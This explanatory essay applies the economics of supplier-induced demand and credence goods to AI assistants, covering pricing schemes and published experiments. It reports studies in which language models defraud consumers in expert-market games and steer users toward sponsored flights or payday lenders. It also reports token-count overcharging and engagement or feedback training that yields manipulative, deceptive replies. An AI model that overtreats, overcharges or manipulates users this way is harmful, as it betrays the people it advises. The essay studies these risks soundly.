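# Which causes of professional induced demand also apply to AI assistants

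## What induced demand is, and why an assistant without income poses a puzzle

Supplier-induced demand is demand that an expert creates by recommending more or different services than a fully informed client would choose. The term comes from health economics, where the expert is a doctor who both diagnoses an illness and sells the treatment. Garages, roofers and financial advisers are in much the same position. Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*, traced it to the gap between what a physician knows and what a patient knows, which lets the physician influence demand for his own services directly, without changing the price.

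AI assistants are starting to play a similar role. An assistant here means an AI system that advises a user and may also do the work it recommends. For example, it can find an error in a spreadsheet and then rewrite the spreadsheet. Unlike a mechanic, it earns nothing from doing the work. The developer, meaning the company that trains the assistant and makes money from its use, may well earn something, but it takes no part in the conversation. So it is unclear whether the economists' explanation of why experts recommend too much applies to assistants at all.

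Suppose the owner of a small online shop tells an assistant that her website has become slow. The cause is a caching option that someone switched off, so the server builds every page from scratch for each visitor instead of sending a saved copy. Switching the option back on takes ten minutes. A worse adviser would propose a rebuild in six stages: an audit, a new host, a new theme, a product database migration, a checkout redesign and testing. The rebuild would also make the site fast, because the new site would come with caching on. The owner, who never heard of the option, would probably be grateful.

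### What counts as inducement

The informed-client benchmark is what the client would ask for if she knew what the expert knows. Inducement shifts her request away from that. An owner who knew about the caching option would ask for the ten-minute change, so the rest of the rebuild is induced. But the benchmark depends on the client. If she also wants a new design and would pay for it even knowing about the caching option, a rebuild may be right for her.

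Economists define induced demand in slightly different ways. *Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000) distinguishes three ways physicians influence how much care patients receive: setting the quantity of a service that the patient cannot buy or resell elsewhere, varying a kind of quality that no contract specifies, and influencing the preferences of a patient who knows less than they do. Only the third is induced demand. McGuire's precise definition, which *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) quotes, also requires the physician to act against his own interpretation of the patient's best interests, so a surgeon who sincerely believes in a useless operation is not inducing demand. The informed-client benchmark is stricter because it compares the recommendation with what the facts support. It is also easier to apply to assistants, because we don't have to determine what, if anything, a language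 model takes the user's best interests to be.

Advice that raises demand is often good advice. Johnson points out that moving patients towards their own optimum is part of a physician's job, and that the definition of induced demand excludes it. If the shop's payment software has a security hole the owner doesn't know about, an assistant that talks her into two days of repairs has increased demand and helped her. We can judge the amount of work recommended only by comparing it with what she would have wanted had she known about the hole.

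Flattery differs from inducement because it need not change what the user asks for. If the owner already believes she needs a rebuild and the assistant praises the plan, the assistant has failed to correct her, which is bad, but it has not moved her away from what she would choose if informed. Flattery can also induce demand, for instance if praise for her ambition leads her to order a seventh stage.

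Over-reliance is a behaviour of the client. An owner who follows every suggestion without checking relies on the assistant too much, even if every suggestion is right. Her habit makes inducement easier when something else encourages it, so over-reliance and inducement often occur together.

In practice, nobody observes the benchmark, so health economists have tried to estimate it by studying patients who are doctors or doctors' relatives. A Swiss survey that Johnson reviews found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. An earlier American comparison found that physicians' families had surgery at least as often as other professionals' families. Doctors differ from their patients in health, income and taste, so neither result settles much. The benchmark is somewhat easier to check in software,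 where a second engineer can switch on the caching option in a copy of the shop's site and measure how fast the pages load.

### Credence goods

The owner who is grateful for an unnecessary rebuild has bought what economists call a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether she needed it. Darby and Karni introduced the concept in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding it to an earlier classification by the economist Phillip Nelson. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, illustrates the older categories with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose properties everybody knows. Clothes are search goods, which buyers inspect before buying, and wine is an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it.

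Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs and the customer notices no difference. He can tell that the problem is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

They distinguish three ways of exploiting such a customer. Undertreatment is doing a cheap repair when the car needs an expensive one. Overtreatment is doing an expensive repair when a cheap one would be enough. Overcharging is doing a cheap repair and billing for an expensive one. The customer's risk depends on what he can check. If he pays only when the car runs and cannot see what the mechanic did, a dishonest mechanic does the small repair and bills for the large one, since doing the large one would waste parts. If the customer asks to keep the replaced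 parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work he didn't do, so he has to do more work to make more money.

The shop owner's position is closer to that of the customer with the parts in his trunk. She can see that she has a new site with a new theme and a new host, but not that she needed none of it. Overtreatment is therefore the main problem in her case, though undertreatment is also possible, since an assistant could suggest the quick setting when the site needs rebuilding. Sellers of expert services can stay honest under certain conditions, which concern what clients can verify and how easily they can go elsewhere.

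### A model of the inducing expert

*Physician behavior and demand inducement*, a commentary on McGuire's chapter from the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, quotes the economist Mark Pauly on why an expert with a conscience would overtreat patients. In his account, physicians would rather tell the truth, but would "surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income". A physician willing to make that trade at all will induce some demand, and the amount is the only open question.

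The standard model makes the trade explicit. In a simplified version, an expert induces i services beyond what the informed client would choose. Each of them earns a margin m. Inducing also carries a psychological cost, c·i²/2, which grows faster than the number of services, because a small exaggeration troubles the expert little and a large one a good deal. The expert's net benefit is

U(i) = m·i − c·i²/2.

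One more induced service adds m to the first term and roughly c·i to the second. The expert goes on until the two are equal, m = c·i, which gives

i* = m/c.

An expert with a margin of 40 and a cost parameter of 20, which represents his conscience, induces two extra services, but he would induce none if his margin were zero.

| Extra services (i) | Psychological cost (c = 20) | Net benefit if m = 40 | Net benefit if m = 0 |
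|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | −90 |

The margin can also be negative. Physicians on capitation receive a fixed sum per patient, so each further service costs them time and brings in nothing. Johnson reports that such physicians spend less time with patients and provide less care. In the formula, a margin of −20 gives i* = −1, one service fewer than the informed patient would want. (As Johnson also notes, findings of this sort do not prove inducement, because doctors facing perfectly informed patients would respond to payment in the same direction.)

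In some versions of the model, c represents lost patients or a damaged reputation instead of conscience. A patient who knows more is harder to persuade, which raises c and lowers i*. An audit study in China by Currie and colleagues, which sent fake patients to physicians who had a financial reason to prescribe, supports this prediction. Some of the patients mentioned in passing that they knew when the medication was appropriate. Prescription rates were 25% higher for those who did not. Johnson reasonably cautions that physicians may have interpreted the remark as a wish for fewer drugs.

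The simple formula leaves out income effects, which matter a great deal for doctors. It predicts that a fee cut reduces inducement. Yet when Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, cut what it paid thoracic surgeons in 1990, the surgeons increased their volume and recovered on average 70% of the lost income. The usual explanation is that a poorer surgeon values the next dollar more. If λ is the value of a dollar to the expert, the optimum becomes i* = λm/c, and a fee cut that lowers m may raise λ by a larger proportion, which increases inducement. McGuire and Pauly (1991) built a general model of this kind, in which the physician maximises profit if there are no income effects and works towards a target income if they are very strong. McGuire later concluded that the target-income hypothesis should be rejected on the evidence.

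An expert who earns nothing from further work has no reason in this model to recommend any, however badly they want money, because λ times a margin of zero is zero. An AI assistant earns nothing from further work, so the model predicts that it will always recommend the ten-minute change for the slow website.

The prediction needs c to be above zero, however. If m and c are both zero, the net benefit is zero for every i, so the adviser is indifferent between the ten-minute change and the six-stage rebuild. Economists usually resolve this indifference by assumption. Erlei and Meub (2026), for example, base their theoretical predictions in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* on the assumption that an expert who is indifferent between honesty and dishonesty chooses honesty. That is reasonable for a doctor, who has usually absorbed some professional ethics. For an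 assistant, it means assuming that training has instilled a reluctance to mislead. If that reluctance is weak, even a very small m produces a large i*. Six unnecessary stages require a margin of 120 when c = 20, but only 6 when c = 1.

### Where a substitute for the margin could enter

The puzzle, then, is whether anything in or around an assistant favours extra service as m does for a doctor. The model requires such a motive, but it need not be money. Johnson counts fear of malpractice suits as a motive consistent with the definition of induced demand, and cites studies suggesting that obstetricians sometimes perform Caesarean sections for their own convenience.

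The obvious candidate for a financial motive is the developer's revenue. If the company earns more when users request more work, it has a margin in the ordinary sense, and it also decides how to train and instruct the assistant. But the assistant gives the advice, so the causal question is whether the company's margin affects that advice.

A training signal could act as m more directly. Developers train assistants by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often. If larger projects or longer exchanges tend to score higher, the score acts as m. The formula then describes what training selects for, whether or not the assistant wants the score.

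The last candidate is a trained disposition, a tendency that training has left in the model and that operates without any reward at the time of use. An assistant might have learned from thorough, expensive-looking human advice that a serious answer has six stages. Similarly, some doctors overuse care even though they gain nothing from it. Strictly speaking, m is zero while the assistant is talking to the shop owner, so the explanation has to lie in how it came to talk that way.

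Some experiments show that a language model with no income of its own can still behave like a seller who has one. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, and later Erlei and Meub placed large language models, the kind of AI system behind current assistants, in a laboratory game that economists designed for human subjects. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and receives 10 points if the expert solves it. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Experts post a price for each treatment. Consumers who stay out of the market keep 1.6 points.

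Suppose an expert charges 3 points for a cheap treatment and 7 for an expensive one, and honest treatment earns a profit of 1 point whichever problem the consumer has. If consumers cannot see which treatment they received, the expert can apply the cheap treatment to a small problem and charge 7, for a profit of 5 points, which is 4 more than honest treatment earns.

Erlei and Meub ran the game with GPT-5.1, a model from OpenAI. The instructions called the roles only "Player A" and "Player B", without hinting at doctors or garages. Without any stated objective, the model in the expert's role tried to defraud consumers where the rules allowed it, much as it did when the researchers told it to be self-interested. When they told it to care about total welfare, or about unequal outcomes, dishonesty nearly disappeared from the one-shot games. The payoffs were the same throughout, and only the weight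 the objective gave to the points changed.

Over sixteen rounds, the two social objectives led experts to behave differently. Experts averse to inequality almost never undertreated, but they overtreated considerably more, so an objective that sounds benevolent can evidently still lead to unnecessary work.

In Erlei's experiments, some of the experts were people, who could delegate their decisions to a language model and, in some versions, choose its objective. The two most popular objectives, by a wide margin, were concern for total welfare and self-interest. Whoever sets the objective can therefore supply an m that the model lacks, though people differ in the objectives they choose.

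These results only partly address the puzzle. The game gives the model a payoff and describes it in the instructions, so a player who ignores it has arguably misunderstood the task. The experiments show that a language model responds to a gain when it has one, but they are not evidence that an assistant has such a gain in a conversation about a slow website.

### A test for a cause

Both links matter, which suggests a two-part test for any candidate driver (a cause that might push an assistant towards inducement): does any part of the system gain from inducement, and does the assistant's behaviour respond to that gain? The system includes the developer and the training process as well as the assistant, and the gain can be a higher training score as well as money.

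Neither a yes to the first question nor excess proves much on its own. A developer may profit from every rebuild, yet its assistant may still recommend the ten-minute change because the profit doesn't influence the assistant's training or instructions. An assistant that proposes six stages may simply have misdiagnosed the fault. The owner then needs a more competent assistant, and a rule about conflicts of interest wouldn't help her.

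Research on doctors shows how easy it is to get the second question wrong. Fuchs found in 1978 that a 10% rise in the number of surgeons per head was associated with 3% more surgery, and he read this as inducement. Dranove and Wehner later applied a similar method to obstetricians, and it appeared to show that more obstetricians caused more births, which obstetricians do not control. Areas with many doctors evidently differed in other ways. Gruber and Owings used a better method, studying a change in what obstetricians stood to gain. As American birth rates fell between 1970 and 1982, obstetricians lost income, and they made up about a tenth of it by performing more Caesareans, which paid better than vaginal deliveries. Johnson regards this as some of the best evidence available, though the effect is modest.

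The equivalent for an assistant would be to submit the shop owner's question many times, with the same site and the same fault, and vary only whether anything gains from a rebuild. If the gain arises at the time of use, for example from an instruction to sell the developer's hosting, a researcher can add or remove the instruction and count the six-stage answers. If the gain comes from the training signal, the researcher must compare models whose training rewarded different things. That experiment costs far more, and few people outside the developers can run it.

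## Developer revenue: when more use pays the company

The company behind an assistant earns money from it, but the assistant itself earns nothing. By late 2026 companies charged for assistants in at least five ways, and an unneeded request makes the company money under some of them and loses it money under others. Some of these companies are operators, such as travel sites and customer-service firms, which build products on models that often come from a developer and decide for themselves how to charge.

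### How assistants earn money

Payment per token comes closest to a doctor's fee for service. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and developers such as OpenAI and Google charge businesses a fixed price for each token a model produces. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats the energy cost of producing text as proportional to its length too. If a token sells for more than it costs, each additional token adds the same profit. A plan for a six-stage rebuild of the shop owner's website therefore earns the developer far more than three lines about the caching option.

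Under a flat subscription, an extra message uses computing time and brings in no extra fee. Developers respond by limiting what they provide, as do doctors on capitation, who are paid a fixed amount per patient. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's list of ChatGPT plans showed a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) of 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 on the Go and Plus plans, and 128,000 on Pro.

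OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. According to AiNews' *ChatGPT Begins Testing Ads While Keeping Answers Independent and Conversations Private*, the test covered adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans, while Plus, Pro and the business plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ads reportedly reached an annual revenue rate of about 100 million dollars within six weeks, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, mention. Each further message is another opportunity to show an ad, so an unneeded request pays whenever the ad earns more than the answer costs. This resembles fee for service with a third party paying the fee. It moves towards commission as payment comes to depend on sales, and OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* describes plans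 for systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". (OpenAI also promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.)

Commission in the strict sense applies to operators that sell things. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to assistants from Expedia, Booking.com and Amazon, which recommend products on their owners' platforms. If such an operator takes a percentage of each sale, it earns money from an unneeded request only when the request leads to a purchase, and it earns more from a more expensive purchase. A financial adviser whose income is commissions paid by fund companies has the same incentive.

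Payment per resolved case is newer. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells businesses an assistant called Fin that answers their customers. Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets a price of 99 cents per resolution, and counts a case as resolved when the customer asks for no further help after the assistant's last answer. Intercom charges once per conversation, even if Fin takes several actions, so extra steps cost Intercom money and earn nothing, but a second conversation earns another 99 cents. A hospital paid a fixed sum per admission faces much the same incentives.

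| Way of charging | Effect of an unneeded request on profit | Closest professional scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Raises it by the margin on each token | Fee for service |
| Flat subscription | Lowers it, unless extra use keeps the customer subscribed or sells a larger plan | Capitation |
| Advertising | Raises it if the ads earn more than the answers cost | Fee for service paid by a third party, or commission |
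| Commission | Raises it if the request ends in a purchase | Commission |
| Per resolved case | Lowers it within a case, raises it if it opens a new case | Fixed fee per case |

### When a flat fee rewards extra use

The entry for flat subscriptions is the least certain one, because a subscriber pays again every month for as long as she stays. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plan costs 20 dollars a month, that serving an average subscriber costs 5 dollars, and that 90% of subscribers renew each month. A subscriber then stays for 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 months on average and is worth 150 dollars to the company. In general, with price p, serving cost s and monthly retention r, and ignoring interest, her expected value is

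V = (p − s)/(1 − r).

Now suppose the assistant induces her to use it more, which costs the company an extra dollar each month and cuts its margin from 15 dollars to 14. If the extra use also raises retention to 91%, she stays for about 11 months and is worth 14/0.09, or about 156 dollars, so the company gains roughly 6 dollars. If retention stays at 90%, she is worth 140 dollars and the company loses 10.

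Retention has to reach about 90.7% for the company to break even. More generally, extra use pays if it reduces cancellations by a larger proportion than it reduces the margin. In the example, cancellations fall by a tenth and the margin by a fifteenth. This condition is much harder to meet for subscribers who already use the assistant heavily.

| Subscriber | Serving cost per month | Retention | Expected value |
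|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no extra use | $5 | 90% | $150 |
| Average, extra dollar of use, stays longer | $6 | 91% | $156 |
| Average, extra dollar of use, no longer stay | $6 | 90% | $140 |
| Heavy, no extra use | $18 | 90% | $20 |
| Heavy, extra dollar of use, stays longer | $19 | 91% | $11 |

A company that charges flat fees would therefore like light users to do more, and heavy users to do less or move to a larger plan. If the company offers tiered plans, a shop owner who reaches her plan's limits at stage three of the rebuild may well pay for the next tier, which makes the flat fee work roughly like a fee for service.

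Whether induced use really raises retention is an empirical question, and comparing heavy with light users doesn't answer it. Subscribers with many problems to solve both use an assistant more and stay longer, whatever it recommends. An unfinished rebuild probably does discourage cancelling, though an owner who realises that she has wasted a month on it may leave at once. A developer can find out by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions of the assistant and watching who renews. Outsiders have no such data. (If the developer goes on to train the assistant on signs of engagement, the same incentive can reach its behaviour by another route.)

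### Margins and lost income

Research on physicians distinguishes two reasons for inducing demand, which don't apply equally to AI companies. One is the profit margin on each extra service, and it fully applies to a company that sells tokens.

The other reason is lost income, which is the usual explanation for why thoracic surgeons operated more after Medicare cut their fees. A company that maximises profit doesn't react this way. It values the ten-millionth dollar as much as the first, so λ in the earlier formula stays constant, and a lower price per token makes inducing demand less worthwhile. It also doesn't weigh income against leisure, as a surgeon does when deciding how many operations to do each week.

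AI developers can still run short of money, though. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) argue in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that language models are expensive to train and run, that usage has outpaced revenue, and that this makes advertising attractive to companies that had earlier described chat advertising as a "last resort". The surgeons responded to insufficient income by doing more of what they already charged for, whereas a developer that starts selling ads adds a new source of income, which may then reward extra messages. Financial pressure is therefore more likely to affect how a developer charges than how an assistant answers a question about a slow website.

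### Does the company's gain reach the model?

The company's gain matters to the shop owner only if it changes the advice. A model has no access to its developer's accounts, so the company has to write its interest into the model's instructions (the system prompt, which users normally don't see) or let that interest influence training. Almost all published experiments have tested instructions, because researchers can change those cheaply.

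In one part of Erlei's study of markets for expert services, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the expert on behalf of a human player. It was told that this player would receive the money it earned, that its customers were real people, and that it should care only about maximising the expert's payoff. When nothing constrained it, the model always chose the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Only 15 to 20% of human experts playing the same game for their own money overcharged. In each group, consumers' total gain fell from 7.4 points with human experts to 3.6 with the model, while the experts' gain rose from 3.2 to 5.2.

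The model cheated for a principal more consistently than most people did for themselves. But it cheated by doing too little and billing for too much, because the rules of the game usually make that the profitable fraud. A company selling tokens instead profits from extra work. Erlei's result shows that a model will serve the person who gains at the client's expense, which is the link in question, but it isn't an example of induced demand.

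The 2026 studies of sponsored recommendations come closer. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt included a suggestion, not an order, to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Users whose messages suggested a privileged background got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for disadvantaged users.

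Another of their experiments involved a service that the user didn't need. A student asked for help with a mathematics problem, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote study services such as Chegg when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model attempted the problem itself in every trial, but Grok 4.1 Fast still mentioned a sponsored service in 47% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. When the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, who make small loans at very high cost, all the models recommended them in more than 60% of cases except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so in at most 1%.

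One could object that these models were just following instructions. A sales clerk whose employer asks her to mention the partner airlines will mention them, and nobody would conclude that she is chasing commission. Wu and colleagues reply that their wording left the choice open, so the choices reveal each model's default stance. But one of their own follow-up experiments favours the objection. They gave the models figures for the user's wealth and for the site's commission, which was 1, 10 or 20% of the price, and fitted the equation

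log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β·(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ·r·cₛ.

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The term α measures a leaning towards the sponsor regardless of these figures, β measures how much the cost to the user counts, and γ measures how much the commission counts. A profit-seeking seller would have a large γ, since a 20% commission on a 1,200-dollar ticket is worth 240 dollars and a 1% commission only 12. Most models leaned towards the sponsor and took some account of the user's wealth, but γ was inconsistent, close to zero for many models and negative for some. Models that nearly always chose the sponsored flight had little room to react to a higher commission, so the estimate isn't decisive. Still, it suggests that the assistants responded much more to the request to favour sponsors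 than to the money at stake, whereas in the earlier model i* rises in proportion to m.

Wu and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, telling the models to act only in the customer's interest, but it did not work reliably. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often in over 90% of cases.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten newer open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. They promoted an unneeded study service in 68% of answers and payday lenders in 96%. The last two figures come from a keyword search, which also counts warnings against a product. The researchers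 checked 30 answers and concluded that this hardly mattered, though 30 is a small sample for that purpose. A stronger reason for caution is that their first attempt at the flight experiment gave a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where the original study implied about 65%. The error arose because they used another language model to sort the answers and gave it too little room to write.

They also found a simple defence. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 1% of the time and the two OpenAI models never did. The sponsor had evidently affected the models' recommendations but not their ability to compare two flights. The shop owner could try something similar by asking for every possible fix with its cost, smallest first. This might work less well for her, because the models were given both flights, whereas somebody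 has to discover the caching option before it can appear in a table.

While these experiments measure what models recommend, Salvi and colleagues measured what people then choose. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a book from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. When participants used a conventional search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. A chat assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised the figure only to 26.8%. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to take the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

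It is harder to say how far the readers were from their informed choice. They could trade their book for one dollar, and those the assistant had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1.2 points in the search group. That drop roughly measures inducement but may overstate it, since some people may have given up a book they liked because the manipulation annoyed them.

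Together, the experiments are strong evidence that an operator's interest affects users once the operator writes it into the prompt. They are much weaker evidence about revenue from tokens or subscriptions. None of these published experiments compares models that differ only in how their developer charges, and a developer would have difficulty training a model to suit one pricing scheme. GPT-5.1, for example, was available to free users of ChatGPT and to businesses through OpenAI's paid programming interface. If it gave needlessly long answers, OpenAI would earn more from the businesses but spend more on serving the free users. A developer's overall incentive therefore depends on its mix of customers. The developer could give the model different instructions in each product, but it would have to do so deliberately, and the instructions could leak or come out in a lawsuit.

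### Charging for tokens that were never used

Payment per token also permits a simpler fraud, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charges twice as much for the same word. The user sees only the word and cannot tell how the model split it.

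The provider's profit is the price of the tokens it reports, minus the cost of generating the actual tokens and the cost of finding a false report that looks plausible. Reporting more tokens raises revenue without raising the cost of generation. Artola Velasco and colleagues considered forcing providers to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers could spot implausible ways of splitting the text into tokens. They proved that finding the longest plausible split is then computationally hard, but they also built a shortcut that finds somewhat longer splits and earns more than it costs to run. They showed that this fraud is possible and profitable, but did not show that any provider commits it.

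This is overcharging, not inducement. The customer gets the same text she would have got from an honest provider but pays too much for it, like a motorist overcharged for a small repair. The distinction is less obvious for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps that the provider often hides but still charges for. A provider that adds fake tokens to the hidden steps is overcharging, and Artola Velasco and colleagues report that other researchers have tried to detect this. If the model actually reasons for ten times longer than the question requires, the customer has paid for unneeded work, which is overtreatment.

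Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They prove that, among schemes that add up a price for each token, only those that price each token in proportion to its number of characters remove the gain from misreporting. Reporting "Damascus" as more tokens would not raise the bill, because the word has eight letters however it is split. Providers could set the price so that their average margin stays the same. But charging by the character does nothing about inducement, because the six-stage rebuild still takes many more characters to describe than the caching option.

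### Changing the price as a remedy

The obvious alternative to per-token charging is a flat fee, which removes the immediate gain from extra work but creates a reason to do too little. In the shop owner's case, that could mean a short answer from a small model that never reads her server's settings. Such an answer costs the developer little and may well recommend a new host, since that is a common remedy for slow websites. If she then hires someone to move the site, the developer has saved money on the diagnosis and she has paid for unneeded work. This differs from capitation, which makes a doctor economise on treatment he would provide himself, because an assistant on a flat fee can economise on the diagnosis while somebody else provides the treatment.

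Charging per resolved case suits her problem better, because the caching option and the rebuild would earn the company the same fee, but the rebuild would cost it far more to carry out. In *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an interview on Stripe's site, an Intercom employee argues that this kind of pricing ties Intercom's income to its users' success, because users can review what Fin resolved. They can check whether a customer's question got an answer, but reviewing finished cases doesn't show them whether the work was necessary.

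The definition of a case then matters, because a company could split the rebuild into six conversations and collect six fees. Intercom's definition can also count a customer who gives up in frustration as a success, because she asks for no further help. Intercom charges 9.99 dollars when Fin finds that a potential buyer meets the criteria of the business using it, and 99 cents when it finds that the buyer doesn't. Intercom therefore earns nine dollars more from a yes, though the business writes the criteria and can check the results. The business can also cap the number of resolutions it pays for, which limits the bill but doesn't improve the advice.

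Reducing commissions looks less promising. If models respond to the instruction to favour sponsors and hardly at all to the size of the commission, then cutting the commission from 20% to 10% will hardly change their recommendations while the instruction stays in the prompt. The commission would have to fall far enough for the operator to drop the instruction.

A more thorough solution is to charge a fixed fee for the case and pass on the cost of the computing without a markup. The company then makes the same profit whether it recommends ten minutes of work or two weeks. In the theory of credence goods, equal margins on the cheap and the expensive treatment make an expert honest. But companies have a commercial reason to avoid this scheme. The Intercom interview says that pricing based on the cost of running the model invites discussion of how much margin the seller should keep.

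Equal margins may not stop a language model from cheating its customers either. In one of Erlei's conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw records of how people had played the game and, like many of them, set prices that earned it 2 points on either treatment. It still gave the cheap treatment to customers who needed the expensive one, although it gained nothing by doing so.

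## Engagement and user approval as training signals

A company that wants people to use its assistant more can measure how they use it and let the measurements influence training, without writing anything in the system prompt. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, measured by messages, session length or return visits. User approval, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, is a different measurement, but developers collect it from the same conversations and can use it in the same ways.

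### How a usage log changes an answer

The developer logs conversations and records whether the user followed each reply by writing again, asking for another version, clicking thumbs up or down, or leaving. A rule chosen by the developer turns this behavior into a label. Under the simplest rule, a reply gets a 1 if the user sent another message and a 0 if she didn't. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label from the conversation so far, so that it can score replies no user has seen. These scores are used to train the assistant. Finally, the developer runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small random group of users and comparing them with everybody else, and releases it if the figures look good.

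A developer can train directly on engagement, using labels based on messages or return visits, or it can train on ratings. It can also keep both out of training and release whichever finished version people use more, which would not break a promise never to train on engagement. This last method gives the developer the least precise control, because it can choose only among the versions it has, and these differ in many ways at once.

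Suppose the assistant correctly tells the shop owner with the slow website to switch on caching. She does, the site speeds up, and she closes the window. Under the simplest rule, this reply gets a 0. If the assistant proposes the six-stage rebuild instead, she writes back to start the first stage, and the reply gets a 1.

| Signal | Answer about caching | Proposal of a rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| She writes again | 0 | 1 |
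| She doesn't ask for another version | 1 | 1 |
| She clicks thumbs-up | Probably 1 | Probably 1 |
| She returns the next day | Only with a new question | Probably, since the rebuild is unfinished |

Engagement signals favour the rebuild, while approval signals are neutral because the user is grateful either way. Her rating can't reflect that the work was unnecessary, because with a credence good she never finds out.

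None of this requires the assistant to want anything. Suppose it would propose a rebuild in 30% of its drafts, that the system has it write four drafts each time, and that the reward model picks a rebuild whenever one is available. The owner then sees a rebuild with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ ≈ 76%.

The assistant is exactly the same as before, and only the selection has changed.

### Chai's experiments

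*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind of selection on Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels. It drafted four replies at each turn, and a reward model built on the smaller GPT-2 chose one. With a reward model trained on 12 million replies to predict whether the user would write again, conversations were about 51% longer than with the same chatbot without selection. The largest reported increase was 70%. GPT-J's parameters didn't change during the test, so it can't have acquired a wish to keep people talking.

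They also ran a thirty-day test with separate groups of new users. The changes below are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it retained about twice as many additional users as prolonging conversations did. This matters for a company that charges a flat subscription, because it gains from extra use only if people stay subscribed longer. A developer that trains on return visits may therefore have less reason to prolong conversations than one that trains on message counts, even though people call both measures engagement.

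The experiment is old, and it concerned entertainment. Someone who chats for an hour with a fictional pirate may be doing what she would choose if fully informed, so longer conversations on Chai aren't evidence of inducement. The paper also still has the letter X in place of some of its results. But Irvine and colleagues do show, with real users and random assignment, that a usage signal can change what people see and how long they stay.

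A reward model can also favour replies that do not benefit the company. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations, some of them from users who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who want a romance are probably more likely both to prompt such messages and to stay longer. But a reward model trained to predict conversation length would learn the correlation whatever its cause and score romantic replies highly, so users would get more of these replies even if they did not prolong conversations.

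### Training on thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. After the simulated users rated its replies, the researchers trained it to give more of the well-rated kinds of reply and fewer of the badly rated kinds. They repeated this cycle with the updated model, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

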